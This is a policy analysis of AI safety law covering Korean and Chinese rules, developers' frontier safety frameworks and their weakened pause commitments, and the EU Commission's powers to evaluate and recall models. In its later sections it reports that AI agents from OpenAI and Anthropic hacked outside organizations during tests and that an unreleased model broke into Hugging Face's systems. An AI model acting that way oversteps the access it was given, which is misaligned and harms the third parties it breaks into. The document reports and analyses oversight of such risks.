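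Even on the narrower reading, the power covers more than paperwork. If a company has found a serious risk and done nothing about it, the breach is the failure to mitigate, and the minister could plausibly order the company to suspend the service until it fixes the problem. A company that tried hard to reduce the risk but only partly succeeded would have a better defense, because the ministry would need to show that the company's efforts fell short of what the law requires. If a company has only failed to submit its results, the obvious order is to submit them, and suspending the service in the meantime would be a heavy response.

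In South Korea, the maximum fine for defying an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum. The act has no criminal penalties. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists only three grounds for fines: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a suspension or corrective order. Breaching the safety duty isn't one of them, so a company that neglects a dangerous model faces no fine unless it also disobeys an order from the minister. According to the US International Trade Administration, a foreign company fined for ignoring an order may then have to appoint a local representative, which adds little deterrence.

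The ministry has promised a one-year grace period before it imposes fines, according to Cooley, and officials have said they may extend it, according to a Korea Herald report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Both accounts describe a delay in fines, not in the duties themselves, so the minister can presumably issue orders already. For now, a company that disobeyed one would risk little more than its reputation and its relationship with the government.

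### China's assessment before launch

China's main rules on generative AI, which date from 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* shows. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*. This category is broad, and Asia Growth Partners' *Generative AI Services Interim Measures* advises companies with consumer-facing services that shape opinion to assume they are covered and complete both steps before launch.

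The company assesses its own service and submits a report with its filing. Although the procedure is called a filing, it works as advance approval, because the company can't launch the service if the authorities refuse to accept the filing. Neither the American laws nor the EU Code gives officials this power over a release.

What the assessment measures comes from a document called the Basic Requirements, which SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes as the standard for the security assessment. China turned an earlier version into a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of that standard, lists 31 risks in five groups:

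- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two problems of accuracy and reliability in sensitive services, such as medical information

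The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of them. A separate set of at least 500 questions tests whether the model refuses what it should. Another 500 test whether it answers what it should, including questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive. The company also may not train on a source if more than 5% of the source's content is illegal or "unhealthy".

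None of the 31 risks is about help with weapons of mass destruction, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, or loss of control. The list does include content that endangers national security and any other content the law prohibits, so a tester could well mark down a model for providing a nerve agent recipe. But the 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample. If 50 of 2,000 questions concern terrorism and the model gives a harmful answer to all of them, that lowers its score by only 2.5 percentage points. It could still pass this part of the assessment, although the refusal test might catch the problem.

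Checking a model's answers is also different from measuring its abilities. The standard requires companies to look for backdoors and monitor for malicious inputs, but not to find out how much a model could help a skilled attacker or whether it would evade its developer's control. The 2024 version, in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, included a line telling providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, but the requirements in the 2025 standard contain nothing similar.

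China's approach has one clear advantage over the EU Code and the American laws: the company doesn't choose its own pass mark. Two companies with equally bad results should both fail. However, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek are among the organizations that drafted the standard, so companies did have a say in it. CSET also doubts how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the intense competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release new models.

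The scope of the rules is a bigger problem for anyone worried about catastrophic risk. They cover only services to the public in mainland China, so a company can use a dangerous model internally, or offer it only abroad, without the assessment. It's also doubtful whether publishing a model's weights counts as providing a service. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI through interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces "etc.", and a file that people download and run themselves doesn't fit that description very well. This gap is large in China's case, because people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times by mid-2026, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

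Once a service is running, the company must reassess it internally after important updates and deal promptly with any safety issues. The standard suggests fixes such as further training. It doesn't specify when a problem is serious enough for the company to withdraw the model.

### What China announced in November 2026

China has no single national AI law. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang promised "foundational" and comprehensive legislation, further rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang also cited several AI safety incidents around the world that year and called on countries to develop safety standards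 together, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026).

Standards for the whole life cycle could cover development and internal use, which the present assessment doesn't, and could add tests for dangerous capabilities. But Wang gave no date, presented no draft, and didn't say that a developer would have to hold back a model above some level of risk. The November announcement also partly repeated the agency's July promise to speed up the law. Until a text appears, the 2023 measures and the 2025 standard still set the requirements a company must meet before launch.

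### Sorting the three laws

Illinois law has one procedural condition, the disclosure statement, and several disclosure duties. The audit is one of these duties, because the developer must publish the findings but can keep selling the model whatever they are. A developer has to halt only if its own framework requires it.

South Korea's law is harder to classify. Submitting results to the ministry is a disclosure duty, but the company must also mitigate the risk. It can keep the model on the market while it does so, so the duty to mitigate isn't a duty to halt. An order from the minister to suspend a service would create a duty to halt for one particular model, with a penalty of about $20,000 for ignoring it.

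China's assessment works as a duty to halt for illegal or offensive content, because a company whose model fails too often can't launch its service. For catastrophic risk, it is only a procedural condition. A model that can talk an amateur through making a nerve agent has to go through the same assessment as a harmless one, and both could pass.

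## What developers' own frameworks commit them to

Whether state law ever requires a large developer to halt depends on what the developer has committed to in its own framework. METR compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include conditions for halting deployment or development. Five of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published a new or updated framework since SB 53 took effect.

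### Which document the law enforces

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, one written to satisfy regulators and one that sets out their own approach to safety.

Anthropic's document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. In the announcement, Anthropic called it the company's compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore probably wouldn't violate SB 53. A court would probably accept Anthropic's public statement of which document it means to be bound by, although the attorney general could argue that the policy counts as a framework whatever Anthropic calls it, because it fits the act's definition quite well.

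OpenAI's equivalent is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28 while keeping the older Preparedness Framework.

Google DeepMind seems to have kept everything in one document. A researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, welcomes this in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and thinks the other two companies didn't need separate documents. Having only one framework also matters legally, because the company can't put its firmest promises in another document that the state can't enforce.

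### What the frameworks promise

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It has four capability thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could plausibly sabotage the organizations relying on them, and automated research. Automated research is the highest threshold, and Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

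For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. At the automated research threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that users backed by a major state, the developer's own employees, and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan calls for extra work, such as ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development activity, and alignment tests, but doesn't oblige the company to stop. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

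It does promise to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model above the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong safety argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

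Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies reach the threshold within months of each other and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic may then go ahead, although it says it would "strongly consider pausing".

Anthropic's CEO and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees that elects some of the directors. Anthropic must explain its reasoning in a public risk report every three to six months, and if it thinks a model is very risky in absolute terms, it must say so there. As a signatory of the EU Code, it would also have to defend the argument about competitors to the AI Office.

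OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more straightforward. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" until further safeguards reduce the risk enough. This resembles the EU Code's rule, probably because the document serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code. The California legislature left a duty to halt out of SB 53, but OpenAI has also made this document its framework under that law. California could therefore penalize OpenAI for breaking its own framework if it released a model it had judged unacceptably risky.

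OpenAI still decides what is acceptable. It sorts models into three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it doesn't rule out releasing a model in any of them. A model in the top cyber tier might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, and OpenAI could still release it with sufficient safeguards. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a tier. It describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and its published document has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the EU Code requires them.

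OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, it must also minimize those risks during development, whether or not it plans a release, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. This is probably the firmest promise to stop in Anthropic's and OpenAI's current documents. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's top leadership decides.

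But the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report on the framework's update. OpenAI promised to first check that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. OpenAI's legally enforceable commitments in the Frontier Governance Framework contain no such exception, so they are stricter on this point than the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

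Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes a rule against broad deployment until an internal governance body approves a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is low enough). A GovAI researcher objects that Google doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

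| Framework | Highest threshold | Consequence | Who decides | Treatment of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Automated research | More safeguards and reporting; delay in two situations | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the trust | Both promises to delay depend on them |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Tier 3 | Safeguards; no release while risk is unacceptable | OpenAI, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | No exception |
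| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Critical | Safeguards during development; halt until OpenAI has specified them | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical Capability Level | Safeguards, then an approved safety case before broad release | An internal governance body | Security pays off fully only if the industry adopts it |

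Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It replaced a February 2025 framework in which Meta had promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, if it couldn't reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise arguably didn't cover a model that merely matched one already available.

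xAI (2026) focuses on individual behaviors in its framework of June 30. It sorts them into potential for abuse (such as vulnerability to users who try to get around safeguards), worrying propensities (such as deceiving the user) and dual-use capabilities (such as hacking). These call for different responses. A developer can often train a bad tendency out of a model, and the limit on lying in xAI's August 2025 framework gave it a reason to. A model that is good at finding software flaws will usually stay good at it, so the developer has to control who can use it and how.

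### How the promises to stop have changed

Anthropic initially made the clearest promise to pause and has since moved furthest from it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but gave Anthropic more discretion over how to measure danger. It dropped tests specified in advance and a fixed safety buffer, on the grounds that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to justify a precise number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when SB 53 took effect, still had the commitment.

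On February 24, 2026, about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The company argued in its new policy that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

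The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The employee accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise from the start, and that changing an unconditional promise into a conditional one was a massive change. The commenter's argument is stronger. Reserving the right to revise a promise is different from making one that applies only if competitors behave well, and few readers of the old policy's opening would have guessed that its promise depended on competitors.

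One argument for the change, made by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that being honest about these constraints is better than making promises the company won't keep. But they fear that other developers will weaken their own policies in response. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders reacted more harshly, concluding that safety commitments from AI labs are worth nothing.

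In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it might pause even outside the two situations involving competitors, and described the change as mostly a clarification. In July it revised the automated research threshold so that a constant or slowing pace of progress would no longer count as crossing it, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools.

OpenAI loosened its promise earlier. Its first Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), published that December, allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI replaced these limits and added the exception for competitors. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the new version had stronger requirements for what it means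 to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critic disagreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, saying it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse had to provide. Without a clear standard, nobody can really tell whether OpenAI has met the requirement.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the timing to models that were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. It's reasonable to revise a threshold once there is a real model to compare it with, since much of the document dates from 2023, when OpenAI had to guess. But a company also has the most to gain from a looser threshold at that point, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more.

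Google DeepMind's changes have mostly been in the opposite direction. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, two months after the final EU Code made acceptable risk the test for going ahead. Version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026 after SB 53 took effect, added earlier warning levels for significant but less severe harm, and stricter security against insiders and well-resourced attackers.

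The other two companies also revised their frameworks around the time SB 53 took effect. xAI's first framework for the law (xAI, 2025) is dated December 31, 2025, the day before it took effect. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new one as significantly updated and more rigorous.

### What developers have done

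Companies have sometimes held models back when no framework required it. In 2019, before any developer had a framework, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for about nine months because it worried about misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organizations for defensive security work. The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks and its promises to delay apply only above the automated research threshold.

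OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 are closer to a pause that a framework required. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, it said it was tightening the isolation of its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

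If OpenAI was as cautious with Astra as it had been with GPT-5.3-Codex, the Preparedness Framework required it to protect against Astra's risks during development, and to halt development if it hadn't yet specified adequate safeguards. But another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into Hugging Face's systems, which was reason enough to pause, and it isn't clear that the paused run was related to Astra. The framework may have required the tighter safeguards but not the pause, which may have been OpenAI's choice.

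OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and described the stronger safeguards the company would use when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The release is consistent with the framework if the safeguards reduced the risk enough, but it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they did.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its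 filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't seem to have required either pause, even though Anthropic had met its highest threshold. The first promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead, and Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have their risks under control, which would be hard to find a few months after the Hugging Face hack. The policy commits Anthropic to maintaining its protections against misuse, so poor filters are a good reason to hold back a model, but it doesn't specifically require that. Amodei presents the measures as voluntary.

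Measure 4.2 of the EU Code would have required Anthropic to hold back from training or releasing its next model if the company had concluded that the risks were unacceptable without better safeguards. Amodei wrote only that the company wanted to meet a higher standard, not that the risk would otherwise have been unacceptable. If a signatory pauses early enough, it may never have to decide whether the Code required it to.

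Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the race is. Both can be right, because a company that stops pretraining for six weeks may lose a good part of its lead, but its smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue, so dangerous models arrive at almost the same time. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost for safety, but it doesn't do much to slow the field.

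Amodei also rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The statement appears in a personal essay and includes no test for when that condition is met, so it would be difficult to enforce under any of these laws.

### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

The duty to comply with its own framework gives a company a reason to promise less or write vaguely, and the frameworks contain plenty of loose wording. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) described the thresholds and procedures it "may utilize" to manage risk, which makes it hard to claim that xAI broke the framework by not using one of them.

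But the dates don't fit this explanation well. xAI published that wording before Newsom signed SB 53, and OpenAI added its exception for competitors even earlier. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after the law took effect, but the employee who led the rewrite had been advocating it for about a year. Anthropic had already put its SB 53 obligations into a separate document, so fear of a penalty gave it little reason to weaken the Responsible Scaling Policy. Competition, the reason Anthropic gave, explains the change better.

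The objection is more convincing about where companies put their promises, because Anthropic can get credit for a firm commitment in its voluntary policy without any legal risk. The penalties are small for a company of Anthropic's size, but a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force it to hand over internal documents.

Defenders of the disclosure laws can reply that the public will notice a vague framework and think less of the company, and to some extent this happens. The press covered Anthropic's change widely, and the Midas Project identified two alleged breaches by OpenAI by reading published documents. But scrutiny can also encourage companies to be vague. Anthropic drew a lot of criticism for withdrawing a promise, and a company that had never made one could not be criticized for that. Journalists can also report a broken or deleted commitment much more easily than one that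 was never made.

The EU's duty to justify is a better answer to vague frameworks, because the AI Office can question a vague framework even if the company never breaks it. OpenAI's case suggests that this works. Its single document for California and the EU plainly bars deploying a model whose risk is unacceptable, a rule that SB 53 alone wouldn't have required. But the EU duty doesn't stop a company from using vague terms such as "holistic judgment".

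The Code also applies only to signatories, so Meta, which has not signed, has no duty under it to justify its limits. In California, Meta can choose how much to promise, but from January New York's requirement for detail may be harder to meet.

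## When the European Commission can order a model off the market

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU, and to fine a developer that refuses. This power doesn't depend on what the developer has promised, whereas a company's framework can stop a release only if it contains a firm enough promise.

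The Commission's powers also cover companies that never signed the Code of Practice. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the powers apply to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. So Meta, which refused to sign, is as exposed to a recall as OpenAI. The Code matters mostly when the Commission sets a fine, because it must take a company's commitments under the Code into account.

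On its help site for the AI Act, the European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if talks aren't sufficient. The formal steps normally run from a request for information to a recall, but the Act doesn't always require the Commission to follow that order.

### Requests for information and access to the model

Under Article 91, a company must give the Commission, on request, the documents that the Act already requires it to keep and anything else the Commission needs to assess whether it complies. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its work. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and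 purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two possible grounds:

- The answers under Article 91 are insufficient to judge whether the company complies with the Act.
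- The AI Office wants to investigate EU-level systemic risks of a model with systemic risk, in particular after the scientific panel has issued a formal alert.

The second ground doesn't depend on a suspected breach, and the words "in particular" mean that the AI Office can act without an alert.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, goes much further by letting the European Commission demand the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off any logging that would record what the testers do. Such access is a big improvement on testing through the public product, where filters may hide what the model can do.

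The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, because the leading developers already hire them. A company can object to an expert but cannot veto the choice.

### Binding commitments

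Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate an EU-level risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

A structured dialogue with the Commission could make a voluntary pause enforceable. Anthropic, for example, can currently end its pause on general releases whenever it likes. If it promised the same pause in a structured dialogue, the Commission could hold it to that promise. The Act refers to commitments to "implement mitigation measures", and a delayed release probably qualifies, since the Code suggests staged access as a safeguard.

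A company also has good reason to make such an offer, because it gets to propose the terms. The risk for the public is that the Commission settles for too little. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments, requested measures don't work, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### The legal test for a recall

Article 93 lets the Commission ask for three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 93* page:

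1. steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
2. measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
3. restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

A recall has the fewest conditions, even though it is the most drastic measure. The Commission must evaluate a model before demanding mitigation, but the clause on recalls doesn't mention an evaluation, a breach or systemic risk. Read literally, the clause lets the Commission recall any general-purpose model when that is necessary and appropriate.

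The Commission would be unwise to rely on that reading. It would struggle to show that a recall was necessary if it had never tested the model, or if a better filter would have solved the problem. Recital 164 of the Act, which Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) reproduces, also presents withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce a provider's obligations. A company could cite it to argue that the Commission must first identify an obligation that the company has broken.

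Under Article 93, the Commission decides whether a measure is necessary, whereas Measure 4.2 of the Code leaves the decision to the company. The Commission can find a measure necessary even if the company sincerely considers the model safe.

But the Commission doesn't have to act, however dangerous the model is. The Act says it "may request" a measure against a general-purpose model, so the Commission could leave a model on the market even if it helped people make nerve agents. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to interrupt AI systems, quotes the Act's stronger rules for national authorities. If the operator of a risky AI system doesn't correct the problem in time, the national authority "shall" take measures to restrict, withdraw or recall it. National authorities must act even over formal violations, like poor documentation, if the provider of a high-risk system, such as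 certain hiring tools, doesn't fix them.

A request from the Commission works much like an order, because a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission can't switch the model off itself, and the recall covers only the EU market, so the company could go on selling the same model in the United States.

### The company's rights, and emergency orders

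A company normally gets a hearing before it has to withdraw a model. Article 94 of the AI Act gives companies that provide models the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a general law on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the company gets its hearing as soon as possible afterward, and the Commission must promptly review the decision.

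Fines follow a separate and slower procedure. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The company can also see the Commission's file, though its outside lawyers and experts can see much more of it than its own staff. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

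The implementing regulation adds an emergency power that Article 93 doesn't mention. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can "order interim measures", including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on evidence that looks sufficient at first sight, that the company has infringed the Act. The regulation has been in force since August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

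This is the closest EU law comes to an emergency power to stop a release. The Commission could use it after a company announces a dangerous model and before the launch, provided it learned of the danger in time. It would not learn in time from a Model Report that arrived on launch day.

The emergency power may not survive a court challenge, though. The Commission based the regulation on two clauses of the AI Act, one about how it conducts evaluations and one about procedure in cases that may end in a fine. Neither mentions interim measures. A company that received an emergency order could argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature never granted. The Commission could reply that the order is only a faster version of the restriction Article 93 already allows. The regulation also provides for these orders only "before opening proceedings", so the Commission might lose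 the option once it has opened a case. That would be strange, and the drafters may have meant only that the Commission needn't wait for proceedings to open.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers and said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but didn't name the recipients (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

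Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests. Most of them weren't yet in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were already in contact with it, but as of mid-September the Commission hadn't said whether either had received a formal request.

By then, the Commission was talking publicly about recalls. Over the summer, AI agents from both companies had hacked outside organizations during tests. When a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents at a press briefing on September 11, the spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Regnier was describing what the law allows and did not announce a plan to use it. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and notes that the Commission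 had not previously raised the possibility in public over specific incidents.

On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen had told the scientific panel on October 9 that the AI Office was asking, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

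Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced either investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had breached any organizations based in the EU.

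The spokesperson's answer suggests that, in these two cases, the Commission has used only Article 91, the mildest of its powers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, but apparently not as a formal evaluation under Article 92.

A formal investigation wouldn't necessarily make a recall more likely. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, but it can ask for a withdrawal without opening them. The main risk to the companies from the investigations reported in December is therefore a fine.

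### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, so the companies' best defense is probably that the AI Act doesn't apply to tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. Under Recital 97, providers' obligations should apply "once" a model is on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude the Commission has no authority over the hacks.

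There is also a policy argument for a broad exemption, since a narrow reading could add to the legal risk for academics. The Act promises not to interfere with scientific research, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that it may already make academics liable when they publish code and models alongside their papers. But a university researcher who shares a small model poses a very different risk from a company that tests its most capable agents on hacking tasks, and a court could take that into account.

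The case for coverage starts with the meaning of placing a model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether a company does this when it only uses the model itself. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives a model to its Dublin office for everyday work arguably does this. The Commission's own guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

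Pistillo admits that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase. It also nearly erases the distinction between placing something on the market and "putting into service", the Act's separate term for the first use of an AI system, including by its provider.

Pistillo finds a second argument more persuasive. A model usually needs tools, permissions and computing resources to do useful work inside a company, and once it has them it is part of an AI system. A company puts that system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. Recital 97 then treats the model inside the system as if it were on the market. On this reading, a coding agent that European staff use could bring its model under the Act months before any customer sees it.

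This argument has two limits. First, Recital 97 also says that the obligations shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that breaks into other organizations' computers might well affect people's rights, but ordinary internal coding might not. Second, the use has to be "in the Union". A company that restricted the model to its American staff might avoid the Act, although Pistillo argues that sharing the output of an internal AI system with European colleagues could trigger it.

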